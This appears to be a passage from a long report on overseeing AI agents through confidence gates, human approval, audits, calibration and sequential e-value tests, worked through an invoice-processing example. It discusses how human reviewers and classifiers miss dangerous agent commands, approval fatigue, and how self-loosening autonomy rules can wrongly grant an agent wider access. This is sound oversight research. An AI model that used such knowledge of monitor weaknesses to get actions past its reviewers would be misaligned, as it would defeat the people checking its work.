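The company can get most of the missing labels for payments refused below the threshold, though this takes effort. A phone call to the supplier will usually settle whether the company owed the money to that account. Missing outcomes are harder to recover in bail decisions. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that for a detained defendant the algorithm can be compared only with the human decision, and that every method of filling in the missing outcome rests on assumptions nobody can verify.

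If nobody makes the calls, the company can still set limits on what the agent's error rate could be. Suppose a clerk approves 950 of 1,000 payments and refuses 50, and later checks find four wrong payments among the 950. The agent's error rate is then between 0.4%, if all 50 refusals were mistakes, and 5.4%, if none were. Valdrighi and colleagues use similar worst-case limits when they retrain a model, so that it doesn't depend on favorable assumptions about cases missing from its training data.

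*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests narrowing the range by using experts' decisions as labels where the experts consistently agree. If every clerk refuses to pay a second copy of an invoice already paid, the company can reasonably count proposals to pay such copies as wrong. This fails where the clerks share a blind spot, which a skilled forger will look for.

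Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction, which compares a score with human reviewers without guessing how refused cases would have turned out. It relies on some reviewers being more lenient than others. Suppose two clerks each get 1,000 payments at random. The lenient one approves 950, of which 12 turn out wrong, and the strict one approves 850, of which seven do. Removing the 100 payments with the lowest scores from the lenient clerk's 950 leaves 850. If only four of those are wrong, the score picked out bad payments better than the strict clerk did. The method can't test approval rates higher than the most lenient clerk's, because the outcomes of the payments that clerk refused are unknown.

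The same gap can cause errors in official paperwork. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may misstate how a system performs. The EU's AI Act requires logs and appropriate accuracy from high-risk systems, so an operator who relies on such figures could file a wrong one in good faith.

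### The 1,053 testers

Most of the record below the threshold is reviewers' opinions, so its value depends on how good the reviewers are. The largest direct test of reviewers is a study Anthropic published in August 2026, which is the source of the 13.6% catch rate used earlier as the example of a bad clerk.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but weren't told which behavior it measured, and they worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. Once in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it didn't run anything harmful.

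Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused a command. Claude Code's auto-mode classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. It would have allowed six that testers refused.

Those figures imply that the classifier and the testers both caught 137 commands and both missed 110. The company would most want a human check on the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but the testers caught only six of those, about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier caught. Adding the testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

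The testers' catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's didn't change. Fatigue may explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't report group sizes for these two figures or whether the dangerous prompt's position was random.

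The study has other limitations. Nothing the testers owned was at risk, and they may have correctly assumed that nothing bad could happen in a test environment. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell whether a few testers were consistently careful or many were occasionally careful. The study also reports no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, and a classifier that blocks more commands overall will catch more dangerous ones. Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product, and published the result in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The programmer Simon Willison, who accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, noted on his blog that the classifier still lets 11% of dangerous commands through.

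Even so, these objections would have to explain a very large gap. A company whose clerks caught errors at three times the testers' rate would still miss about six in ten.

### Approval rates in live use

The same article reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Perfect reviewers would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were fine, so the figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness.

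Anthropic compares this rate with the 39% of Claude's plans that users reject. The contrast suggests that people engage more with a plan, which they can read and have opinions about, than with a line of shell code. But rejecting a plan often means the user wants the task done another way, and plans probably deserve rejection more often than single commands do. Because the two rates measure different things, the gap between them doesn't show a difference in vigilance.

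Anthropic also examined live sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates are more relevant to operators, but they also have a selective-labels problem. Anthropic examined only sessions that an automated safety system had already flagged, and a model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing different work.

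### Independent evidence on reviewers

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 unpaid volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent. In one scenario, which is close to the invoice company's work, the user has said that an outside auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file with a harmless-sounding name, which it built from raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

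The volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests when shown an ordinary prompt, and 32.5% when shown the user's instructions and a full log of events. They approved 24.2% when the display also linked the relevant events into one statement of what the action would do, though the difference between that display and the plain log could be due to chance. But they also refused more legitimate requests, up from 8.3% to 14.2%, and took about twice as long per decision.

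These volunteers caught between 45% and 76% of the unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that half the requests were unsafe, and people who often find problems keep looking for them. A clerk who sees one bad payment in a hundred has little reason to stay alert. Anthropic's set-up, with a single danger among many routine prompts, is closer to live work in that respect.

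*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents in public software projects, with 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from people's first reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

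The agents may have improved, since their makers updated them during the study, and rising approval would then have been sensible. Nobody measured the quality of the code. Comments fell most steeply among the reviewers whose approvals had risen most, which fits habituation somewhat better but would also fit reviewers finding less to criticize.

### What an approval is worth as a label

Suppose 2% of the payments an agent proposes are wrong. If a reviewer catches a share h of the wrong ones and refuses a share b of the right ones, the share of approved payments that are wrong is

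0.02(1 − h) / [0.02(1 − h) + 0.98(1 − b)].

The table applies this to three kinds of reviewer. The 2% refusal rate in the top row is an assumption, since Anthropic published none.

| Reviewer | Wrong payments caught | Right payments refused | Wrong among approved | Wrong among refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 2% | 1.8% | 12% |
| Like Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, ordinary prompt | 45% | 8.3% | 1.2% | 10% |
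| The same volunteers' peers, best display | 75.8% | 14.2% | 0.6% | 10% |

An approval from the weakest reviewer is almost useless as a label because it lowers the chance of an error only from 2% to 1.8%. An approval from the best reviewer lowers it to 0.6%, which is still three times the company's limit for payments.

Refusals are poor labels too. In every row, about nine in ten refused payments were correct, because correct payments are so much more common than incorrect ones that even a low rate of mistaken refusals produces far more refusals than the real errors do. (Live reviewers who expect few errors would probably refuse fewer correct payments than the volunteers did.) A company that trains its score to predict refusals will mostly be training it to predict the clerk's mistaken ones.

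In the previous section's test, 1,497 payments without an error would show that fewer than one in 500 are wrong, provided that somebody establishes whether each payment was correct. If the only evidence is that a clerk approved all 1,497, and the clerk catches 13.6% of errors, the same calculation shows only that fewer than about 1.5% are wrong, which is seven times the limit.

### How a stricter threshold can weaken review

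When errors get through, the natural response is to raise the threshold so that people check more. Suppose the present threshold sends a bookkeeper 50 corrections a day to review, four of them wrong, and a stricter one would send 50 more, two of them wrong. Suppose also that the bookkeeper tires as the testers seemed to, catching 17% of errors in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that.

At the present threshold, the bookkeeper catches an average of 0.68 errors a day. At the stricter one, with six errors spread evenly over 100 reviews, the average is 3 × 0.17 + 3 × 0.05, or 0.66, so the company spends another $200 a day on reviews and catches slightly fewer errors. Reviewing the lowest scores first would raise the average to 0.78, because the bookkeeper would still see the four riskier errors in the first half of the day, when fresher. Compared with the present threshold, the company would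 then catch one more error every ten days and spend another $2,000 on reviews over that time.

A sharp step at 50 is a simplification, and a bookkeeper who takes breaks isn't working in one long session. Still, companies that sell agents share this worry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes responses in which Perplexity and Anthropic both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argues that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

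Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking how long requests wait, how fast reviewers approve them and how often they overrule the agent. If the load goes over the limit, the system should slow down or pause low-priority agents, or the company should add reviewers.

### Random audits and planted errors

To learn about the actions that ran without review, the company has to properly check a random sample of them. If auditors choose entries that look odd, they will find more errors per hour, but they can't use the results to estimate the overall error rate.

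Corrections needn't all have the same chance of being audited, as long as the log records each one's chance. Suppose 2,000 corrections scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and 8,000 scored higher. The company audits 200 from each group and finds eight errors in the lower group and two in the upper. Each error found represents ten in the lower group and 40 in the upper, so the estimate is 80 + 80 = 160 errors, or 1.6%. Pooling the 400 without weights would give 2.5%. Auditing more heavily just above the threshold is worth the extra calculation because a change of threshold would affect those corrections first.

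The company can test its reviewers by planting errors in the approval queue. Reid and colleagues suggest using known-bad cases and replays of past near misses. For the replays, someone with plenty of time should judge each case first, so that the company can compare that judgment with what reviewers decide under a normal load. The software must prevent any planted action that a reviewer approves from being carried out, as Anthropic's did.

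Measuring a clerk's catch rate with planted errors is slow. A clerk who reviews 40 payments a day, with one planted error per 100 payments, will see about two a week, so 100 planted errors take about a year. If the clerk catches 14 of those 100, the true catch rate is between about 8% and 22%. Planting errors more often would give an answer sooner, but it would also give the clerk more to find, so the test would overstate how vigilant the clerk normally is.

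Yu and colleagues propose two measures for code review that take less effort: rotating reviewers, and having someone recheck some approvals when one person has approved a long unbroken run. Such a run doesn't prove that anything is wrong, but it is a sensible place for a few extra checks. Both measures would also suit a finance team.

### Double review

When two people check the same cases without conferring, the overlap in the errors they find can be used to estimate how many they both missed. Ecologists count fish this way. If one clerk finds ten wrong payments in a batch, another finds eight, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8/4 = 20. The clerks found 14 different wrong payments, so they both missed about six.

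The calculation assumes that the errors one clerk finds are no easier than average for the other to find. Anthropic's figures, for which the true total is known, show what happens when that assumption fails. The testers caught 143 dangerous commands, the classifier caught 937, and 137 were on both lists, so the formula estimates a total of 978. The true total was 1,053. Both had missed 110 commands, but the formula would have put that number at 35. The company should treat such an estimate as a minimum.

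Two reviewers may also disagree about what counts as an error. Turan had a language model label 125 coding actions as three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Disagreement matters less for invoices, because an account number is either right or wrong, but the company should decide how to treat any unclear cases before the clerks start.

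### Running some actions below the threshold

An audit of executed actions can't show what would have happened if the blocked actions had gone ahead. In research on lending, the usual remedy is exploration, which means accepting some cases that the rule would reject to see what happens. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, cites earlier work showing that a fixed threshold can lock later policies into poor decisions, while a policy that accepts some cases at random can eventually learn the best rule.

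Wei analyzes a simplified case in which all applicants look alike and finds that the best policy depends on how much later gains count. If they count for less than present ones, the best policy is more lenient at first, while there is most to learn, and may eventually stop accepting applicants for good, but if only the long-run average matters, it never stops entirely. Yang and colleagues add that exploration must exceed a minimum level before it improves what the decision-maker can guarantee, so a few random acceptances may cost money and provide no information.

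For ledger corrections scoring between 0.91 and 0.95, the company could release one in ten without review, wait a week, and then check every one it released. It would learn whether anybody notices the wrong ones unprompted and whether they cause trouble in the accounts. In the calibration set, 8.9% of corrections in this band were wrong. If each check costs $4 and each undo $6, a released correction costs about $4.53, compared with $4 for the review it skipped. The cost is this low only because a bookkeeper can still restore the old figure a week later, so the company should leave out any entry that will go into a tax return or trigger a payment before then.

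### Payments, where nobody can experiment

For irreversible actions such as payments, the company can record what the gate would have done while a clerk continues to decide every case. This avoids releasing doubtful payments at random to find out which are fraudulent, which would risk sending money to fraudsters. The clerk shouldn't see the gate's result, so that the two decisions stay independent. When the supplier's statement arrives at the end of the month, the company can compare both decisions with it.

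This gives real outcomes for the payments that went out, including those the clerk approved but the gate would have held. For payments the clerk refused, someone has to call the supplier, using a number from the company's own files. If calling about every refusal is too much work, a random sample will do.

Reid and colleagues also advise having people do some of the work themselves, mainly so that they keep the skill. That work can also be used to check the agent. If a bookkeeper prepares every fiftieth payment from scratch without seeing the agent's version, any difference between the two is a far better label than a click on "approve".

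Near misses also provide evidence of the agent's errors. A bank may reject a transfer because the name and account don't match, or a clerk may spot a forged invoice minutes before the payment is released. The company should log these cases even though it lost no money, because each is a wrong proposal with a known answer, and wrong payments are rare. The log should record which check stopped the payment and whether a later check would have caught it, since an error that only the last check could stop came close to causing a loss.

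### An audit of the invoice agent

Suppose the agent has been live for several months, and the gate has let 10,000 ledger corrections through without review. Twelve complaints have come in, all justified. The finance manager divides 12 by 10,000 and gets an error rate of 0.12%, which seems to justify lowering the threshold.

The company instead draws 400 of the 10,000 at random and has a bookkeeper check each one against the invoice and the purchase order. At ten minutes each, this costs about $3,200. Six of the 400 are wrong, which gives an error rate of 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55% to 3.2%. The error rate is therefore at least four times, and probably about twelve times, what the complaints suggested.

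The 1.5% rate is not alarming in itself, since it is within the 5% limit the company set before launch. The calibration set's rate of 2.5% at this threshold also lies inside the interval, so the agent is doing about as well as the tests predicted.

An error rate of 1.5% means about 150 of the 10,000 corrections were wrong. People noticed 12 of them, or about 8%. The company had assumed people would notice 80%, and it had estimated the value of a daily check of the change log in the hope that the check would raise that share to 97%. Given the uncertainty in the audit, there could be anywhere from 55 to 324 wrong corrections, so the share people noticed could be between about 4% and 22%, still far below 80%.

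Some of the gap may close as more complaints arrive. If the number of complaints eventually doubles, the share will rise to 16%. But the bookkeeper who did the audit may have missed errors too. Planting 20 known errors among the 400 would help estimate how many. If the bookkeeper found 16 of the 20, the best estimate of the error rate would rise from 1.5% to about 1.9%, and the noticing share would drop to about 6%. The six errors should also be checked for a common cause. If four of them came from one supplier's confusing invoice layout, the easiest remedy is probably to change how the agent reads that layout.

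At a noticing share of 8%, the average loss from a wrong correction is about $184 instead of $45. By the earlier formula, that implies a threshold near 0.98, whereas the finance manager had been about to lower the threshold.

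## When the evidence justifies moving a threshold

The audit of the ledger corrections found nothing wrong with the agent, whose 1.5% error rate was in line with the tests before launch. But errors do more harm than the company had assumed, because people notice only about 8% of wrong corrections in time to undo them.

If 8% of wrong corrections are noticed, a wrong correction costs $184 on average, and the threshold is 1 − 4/184, or about 0.98. If the company had counted on its daily check to raise that share to 97%, it would have been using a threshold of 0.66. The 8% is a rough estimate, but any share between 4% and 22% puts the threshold between 0.975 and 0.979.

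### Refit, move or reclassify

The company can respond to new evidence in three ways, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

| Change | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the score | Checked outcomes that don't match the scores | A new figure for what an error costs |
| Move the threshold | New figures for losses, the noticing share, review costs or the catch rate, or enough checked outcomes to show that another threshold meets the error limit | A few weeks without complaints |
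| Reclassify the action | A tested undo, or a change in what the action sets off | Any error rate, however low |

A company can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose an audit shows that corrections scored 0.98 are right only 95% of the time. Refitting lowers their score to 0.95, so a threshold of 0.98 now holds them for review. If the company also raises the threshold to 0.99 because of the same errors, it will review many corrections that would have been cheaper to run without review.

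Whether to reclassify an action as reversible or irreversible depends on whether it can be undone, not on the agent's track record. If a software update makes the ledger's change log delete old figures after a week, ledger corrections can no longer be undone after a week.

### Refitting a score

Temperature scaling adjusts every confidence score with a single number, the temperature. The simplest version converts a score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by the temperature and converts the result back into a probability. A temperature of 2 turns 0.99 into 0.91 and 0.95 into 0.81, and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

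Isotonic regression fits a rising step function instead. It sorts past actions by score, and wherever a higher-scored group was right less often than a lower-scored one, it merges the two and assigns them their combined success rate. If equal-sized samples were 94% right at a score of 0.96 and 92% right at 0.97, both scores become 0.93. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) notes that such methods correct the confidence estimates without changing the model's predictions.

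Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested isotonic regression and temperature scaling on five open models and three sets of math problems. For a score based on the tokens of the final answer, isotonic regression cut the calibration error by 38% to 96%, and temperature scaling by 20% to 85%. Fifty labeled cases were enough for a large improvement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also gives fifty as the number for refitting a score in a new setting, and explains that a model's ranking of cases carries over well even when its confidence levels don't.

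But fifty cases are too few for the invoice agent. Ma and colleagues found that easier problem sets needed more labels, because a small random sample of an accurate model's answers contains very few errors. If the error rate is 1.5%, there is a 47% chance that fifty ledger corrections contain no errors, and a staircase fitted to fifty correct actions gives every one of them a score of 1. The company should refit on several hundred checked corrections, checking a larger share of those with lower scores and weighting the data to correct for the uneven sampling.

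### The actions next to the threshold

As with the calibration set, the company has to look at the error rate just above the threshold, not at the average. In the earlier example of a weighted audit, 4% of the corrections scored between 0.95 and 0.97 were wrong, and 1% of those with higher scores. At $184 per error, the costs compare as follows:

| Score | Corrections | Error rate | Expected loss if run | Cost of review |
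|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.97 | 2,000 | 4% | $7.38 | $4 |
| Above 0.97 | 8,000 | 1% | $1.84 | $4 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.6% | $2.95 | $4 |

On average, running a correction costs less than reviewing it, but the top row shows that a fifth of the corrections should go to a bookkeeper. The 4% error rate comes from eight errors in 200 checks, so the true rate could be from 1.7% to 7.7%. The break-even rate of 2.2% lies inside that range, so the audit is only suggestive evidence for a higher threshold.

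### Finding errors sooner instead

The comparison with the $4 review assumes that the bookkeeper catches every error. Reviewing those 2,000 corrections costs $8,000, and about 80 of them are wrong. Catching all 80 would prevent about $14,800 in losses, but catching half would prevent only about $7,400, less than the reviews cost.

Better detection afterwards may be cheaper than raising the threshold. Suppose the agent makes its 10,000 corrections over 100 working days, and a bookkeeper spends half an hour a day reviewing the change log. At the hourly rate used so far, this costs $2,400. Each error found in time saves $194 (the $200 harm less the $6 undo), so the review pays for itself if it catches 13 of the 160 errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. If it raised the share of errors noticed from 8% to 60%, it would save about $16,000. The cost-based threshold would then fall back to 0.95,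 the company's current setting.

The company was wrong about the 80%, so it shouldn't assume the 60%. It could plant 40 wrong entries in the copy of the log that the bookkeeper reads. If the bookkeeper finds at least 30, the company can be 95% confident that the check finds more than 60% of errors like those. Until it has that result, the threshold should be 0.98.

### Rules that loosen by themselves

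Some published designs would have adjusted the threshold without an audit. *Dynamic Confidence Bands per Action Type* (Assuncao, 2026) describes a gate that keeps two thresholds for each type of action. An action runs if its confidence is above the higher threshold, goes to a person for review if it is below the lower one, and gets a quick check if it is in between. After every action, the software records the outcome and, without human involvement, recalculates both thresholds from a sliding window of recent outcomes, raising them for failures and lowering them for successes.

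Keeping a separate record for each type of action is sensible, since good chat replies don't show that an agent handles payments well. But even within one type, recent success is weak evidence. An agent that gets 0.5% of its payments wrong, two and a half times the company's limit, still has a 61% chance of making no errors in 100 payments.

A sliding window also gives the agent many chances to produce an error-free window by luck. With a 2% error rate, any given window of 100 actions has a 13% chance of being error-free, but the chance of at least one such window in the first 1,000 actions is about 97%.

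The recorded outcomes may also be wrong. Suppose the software treats a ledger correction as successful until somebody complains. If an agent gets 1.5% of corrections wrong and people notice 8% of those errors, almost nine in ten windows of 100 corrections will show no errors, and the thresholds will keep falling because most errors go unnoticed.

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a more cautious rule. Each agent gets a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions, weighted 25% for accuracy, 20% each for safety, consistency and compliance, and 15% for efficiency. The score places it in one of four tiers, from read-only access to full access with checks only afterwards. An agent moves up only if its score stays above the promotion threshold for the whole window. That threshold is five points above the bottom of the new tier, to keep agents near the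 boundary from switching back and forth. An agent moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a floor or the software detects planted instructions.

Two other AWS practices would be worth copying. AWS mixes in test cases with known right answers, and it reruns a set of tests whenever somebody changes the agent's prompt, configuration or tools. A single unauthorized tool call in the adversarial cases blocks the new version.

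The promotion rule itself is too weak for payments. Fifty actions without an error show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 6%. The weighted average can also hide poor accuracy. If the accuracy mark is the percentage of actions done correctly, an agent that gets 85% right and has full marks for everything else scores 96.25, just above the 96 needed for full access. It keeps that access until its accuracy falls below 64%. (Wrong actions would probably lower some of the other marks, and the separate safety floor would stop some of these agents.)

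Another weakness is that the safety mark depends on how often operators reject proposals. If they reject 30%, the mark can be at most 70, so a tired clerk who approves everything helps the agent towards promotion. The agent also has a single score for all its actions, so fifty good ledger corrections could qualify it to send money.

### Why repeated looks spoil an ordinary test

Even with a stricter window, repeated chances make a false pass more likely. An agent with an error rate exactly at the 0.2% limit has a 5% chance of passing the fixed test for payments, which requires 1,497 in a row without an error. Suppose the agent makes one error and the company, instead of accepting the failure, extends the test to 2,371 payments with one error allowed. Each test has a 5% false-pass rate on its own, but the agent's chance of passing one or the other is 7.6%. If the company keeps extending the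 test, the agent will eventually pass.

A manager who sees an agent's error count every morning will want to move the threshold when the count looks good. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) points out that operators monitor agents continuously and may stop them at any time based on the data. It recommends e-values, a measure of evidence that remains valid even when the decision to stop depends on the data. Companies already use tests based on e-values to approve software releases.

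### A test that allows any number of looks

An e-process is a running e-value, and it works like a series of bets. The company starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that the agent's error rate is at or above the limit α. After each checked action, it multiplies its capital by

- 1 + λα if the action was right
- 1 − λ(1 − α) if it was wrong

Here λ is the size of the bet, which the company must choose before it knows the outcome. If the claim is true, these bets are fair at best, so the capital doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most one in 20. The company can therefore check the capital after every action and stop as soon as it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false pass across all the checks. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same guarantee to evaluate language models with fewer labeled cases.

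*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) builds a gate on this idea. Its largest bet is 1/(2(1 − α)). At that bet, with a limit of α = 2%, each correct action adds about 1% to the capital and each error halves it. Turning $1 into $20 then takes 296 correct actions if there are no errors, 364 if there is one, and 432 if there are two.

A test with a fixed sample size would need 149 actions without an error to test the same limit, so being able to check the results at any time roughly doubles the minimum. The theory allows the company to double its bet, which would bring the minimum back to 149, but a single error would then permanently reduce its capital to zero.

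A 2% limit suits the company's payments of up to $400 to accounts already on file. If the company loses half of a wrong $400 payment, or $200, a $4 review breaks even when 2% of such payments are wrong. If the agent proposes 15 of these payments a day and the company tests the gate in the background while the clerk keeps deciding, the group passes after 20 working days without an error. The results can arrive in monthly batches, as long as the company counts every payment the gate would have run.

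The same arithmetic applies to the audit of 400 ledger corrections, six of which were wrong. Against a limit of 5%, the capital would have grown to about $435, which is strong evidence that the agent meets that limit. Against a limit of 2%, the company would have finished with 85 cents. The observed error rate of 1.5% is below 2%, but 400 checks are not enough to show that the true rate is also below 2%.

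For ordinary payments, which have an error limit of 0.2%, the test takes nearly 3,000 payments if the agent makes no errors, or 75 working days at 40 a day. An agent whose true error rate is half the limit would need about 9,700 payments on average to pass, which is roughly a year's work. Reviewing ordinary payments is the practical choice for now.

The size of the bet matters a great deal at such strict limits. Khosravi and Huo's software sets the bet from the average result so far. With a perfect record and a 2% limit, the bet is only 0.02, and the agent would need about 7,200 correct actions instead of the 296 needed with the largest bet. With a 0.2% limit, it would need about 750,000. The difference is much smaller at the limits used in their main experiments, which were between 5% and 30%. A company with a strict limit should fix a large bet in advance.

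Testing several thresholds also takes more evidence. Khosravi and Huo run a separate e-process for each of 15 candidate thresholds and apply the most permissive threshold that has passed. Each e-process has to reach $600 instead of $20 to keep the combined chance of a false pass low, which takes 631 correct actions at the 2% limit.

### Results on 480 streams, and what they depend on

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on eight sets of questions in medicine, finance, law, science and math. The models answered between 5% and 34% of the questions incorrectly. Each set was run ten times at each of six error limits, producing 480 streams of answers. In every stream, the error rate among released answers stayed at or below the limit after an initial settling-in period.

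Conformal risk control, the method for fitting a threshold once before launch, also had no violations, but it released no answers in 26 of the 48 combinations of question set and limit. In the eight comparisons the paper features, with limits from 5% to 25%, the new method released between 29% and 72% of answers.

The 480 streams replay the same eight sets of answers, so they are less varied than 480 independent streams would be. The method also refused to act in nine of 16 harder tests that arranged the questions to imitate a sudden change. It never exceeded the limit in those tests either. Refusing is the right response when no threshold is safe, but a company would still have to do the work by hand.

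The guarantee covers only mistakes detected by the verifier, the check that decides whether an action was right. In the main experiments, the verifier was an automatic rule that made no errors. Khosravi and Huo also flipped up to 20% of its verdicts at random. This slowed certification but did little harm, because most actions were correct, so most of the flipped verdicts were false alarms that made the agent look worse than it was.

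Missed errors make an agent's error rate look lower than it is. Suppose the company relied on complaints to find errors in ledger corrections. If an agent got 10% of corrections wrong and only 8% of those errors were noticed, its error rate would appear to be 0.8%. It would pass the test for a 2% limit after about 660 corrections.

Checking only a random sample of answers is allowed, but in a separate test with a 40% error limit, checking one answer in ten made the first certification take ten times as long. The error rate also exceeded the limit at some point in six of 20 runs, compared with one of 20 when every answer was checked.

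The sample also has to include actions that the gate held, because of selective labels. If it includes only actions that passed a gate set at 0.95, it can't provide the evidence needed to lower the threshold to 0.91.

Passing the test shows that the agent's error rate was below the limit at least some of the time, but the rate could still rise later. The simpler version of the method never withdraws a threshold that has passed, so the company needs a separate alarm for such a rise. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes e-detectors, a related tool for detecting when an error rate changes.

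### Controlling only the long-run average

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, tightens a threshold after each error and loosens it slightly after each correct action. With a 2% error limit, one error tightens the threshold as much as 49 correct actions loosen it, so the threshold settles where about 2% of actions are wrong.

That keeps the average near the limit over a long period, but not at any particular time. Ten thousand payments could include 200 wrong ones, all in the first month. The method also keeps loosening while things go well, so if it were applied to payments, it would lower the threshold until money went to the wrong account. In the eight comparisons, Khosravi and Huo found that the method exceeded the limit at some point in every run.

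The company cares mainly about the total cost of ledger corrections, so a method like this might suit them if somebody checked the outcomes. It doesn't suit actions where a bad month can't be made up for later.

### Tightening on weak evidence

The company should require much stronger evidence to loosen a threshold than to tighten one. Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, proposes a similar rule, under which checks increase immediately after a failure and decrease only after sustained success. The document is an individual draft with no formal standing, but the rule makes sense because wrongly loosening a threshold tends to do more harm than wrongly tightening one.

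Suppose an agent makes payments of about $400 to accounts on file, and each review costs $4. If the true error rate is 5% and the company stops reviewing too early, each payment carries $10 in expected losses, $6 more than a review would have cost. At 15 payments a day, the difference adds up to $22,500 a year until somebody notices. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a review saves only $1, so each unnecessary review wastes $3. An agent with that error rate needs about 450 payments on average to pass the sequential test, so reviewing them all wastes a one-time total of about $1,350.

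The response to an error can be too strict, though. Suppose the company returned to full review after every wrong payment and required 296 new payments in a row without an error before ending it. An agent with an error rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the limit, would need about 680 payments on average to meet that requirement. It would then make its next error about 200 payments later, on average, so fewer than a quarter of its payments would run without review.

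A better rule is to review everything for a week while someone looks for the cause. Under this rule, the same agent would run about 73% of its payments unreviewed. If the investigation finds nothing has changed, the company doesn't have to repeat the test, because the test already allowed for occasional errors. If it finds a new kind of forgery or a changed invoice format, the old result no longer applies and the company has to start the test again.

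For ledger corrections, the company could check 50 a week at random and respond when two or more are wrong. If 1% of corrections are wrong, this rule raises a false alarm in about 9% of weeks. If the error rate has risen to 5%, the rule has a 72% chance of detecting the rise in any given week. The checks cost $400 a week, and a false alarm leads to some extra reviews.

### When the model, the tools or the users change

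The same confidence score can be right for an old model and wrong for a new one. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, September 2026) examined this using 4,989 recorded runs by ten models on 500 programming tasks. A separate predictor read each run as it progressed and predicted success or failure once it was at least 95% confident. In the first test, it learned from nine models' runs and then judged runs by the tenth.

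Overall, when the predictor predicted success, its average confidence was only two percentage points above the actual success rate. For GPT-5-mini, however, its confidence averaged 97%, while only 78% of the runs succeeded. Correcting for that model's lower success rate still left a gap of about 14 points, and the correction requires outcomes an operator wouldn't have in advance. The predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar gap of 11 points.

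Both gaps persisted when Cao changed the training models and the tasks. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.975 widened the gap for GPT-5-mini. Most other combinations transferred fairly well, and the test found no broad difference between agents. The pattern did not appear in a second set of tasks, but that set was a weak test because the predictor never predicted success for GPT-5-mini there. Cao did not test a remedy, but recommends checking calibration directly on each new agent.

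A correction fitted to one model can also make another model's calibration worse. In one test by Ma and colleagues, applying a mapping fitted to a Qwen model's scores to a Llama model raised the Llama model's calibration error by 0.46, from about 0.17 uncorrected. Applying a Llama mapping to Qwen did no harm, so nobody could have predicted the result from the average.

A model that is better overall can still be worse at some tasks. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 8.3% of the prompts. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, that average fell by 3.9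 points, almost entirely because of small departures from the required format.

Xu and Wu chose question sets on which the models had room to change, so results on routine invoices would probably change less. Formatting still matters for an agent, since a payment tool may reject a badly formatted call. After an upgrade, the company should run the new agent on old invoices and check which ones it now gets wrong, not just how many.

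Not all of the old record becomes useless when something changes:

| What changed | What happens to the old record | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model, prompt or tools | It no longer measures the agent's error rate | Keep the invoices and right answers, and run the new agent on them |
| The judge or its instructions | The outcomes remain valid, but the scores don't | Score the logged actions again and refit |
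| The mix of invoices | It remains valid within each kind of invoice | Reweight it |
| A new invoice format or type of fraud | It is no guide to the affected invoices | Discard that part and collect new outcomes |
| The people who use or check the ledger | The noticing share and catch rate are out of date | Measure them again |

Reweighting old cases doesn't require new outcomes. Feng and colleagues estimate the weights from recent unlabeled cases and cap them so that a few old cases can't dominate the result. Reweighting can't account for a kind of invoice that never appeared in the old record.

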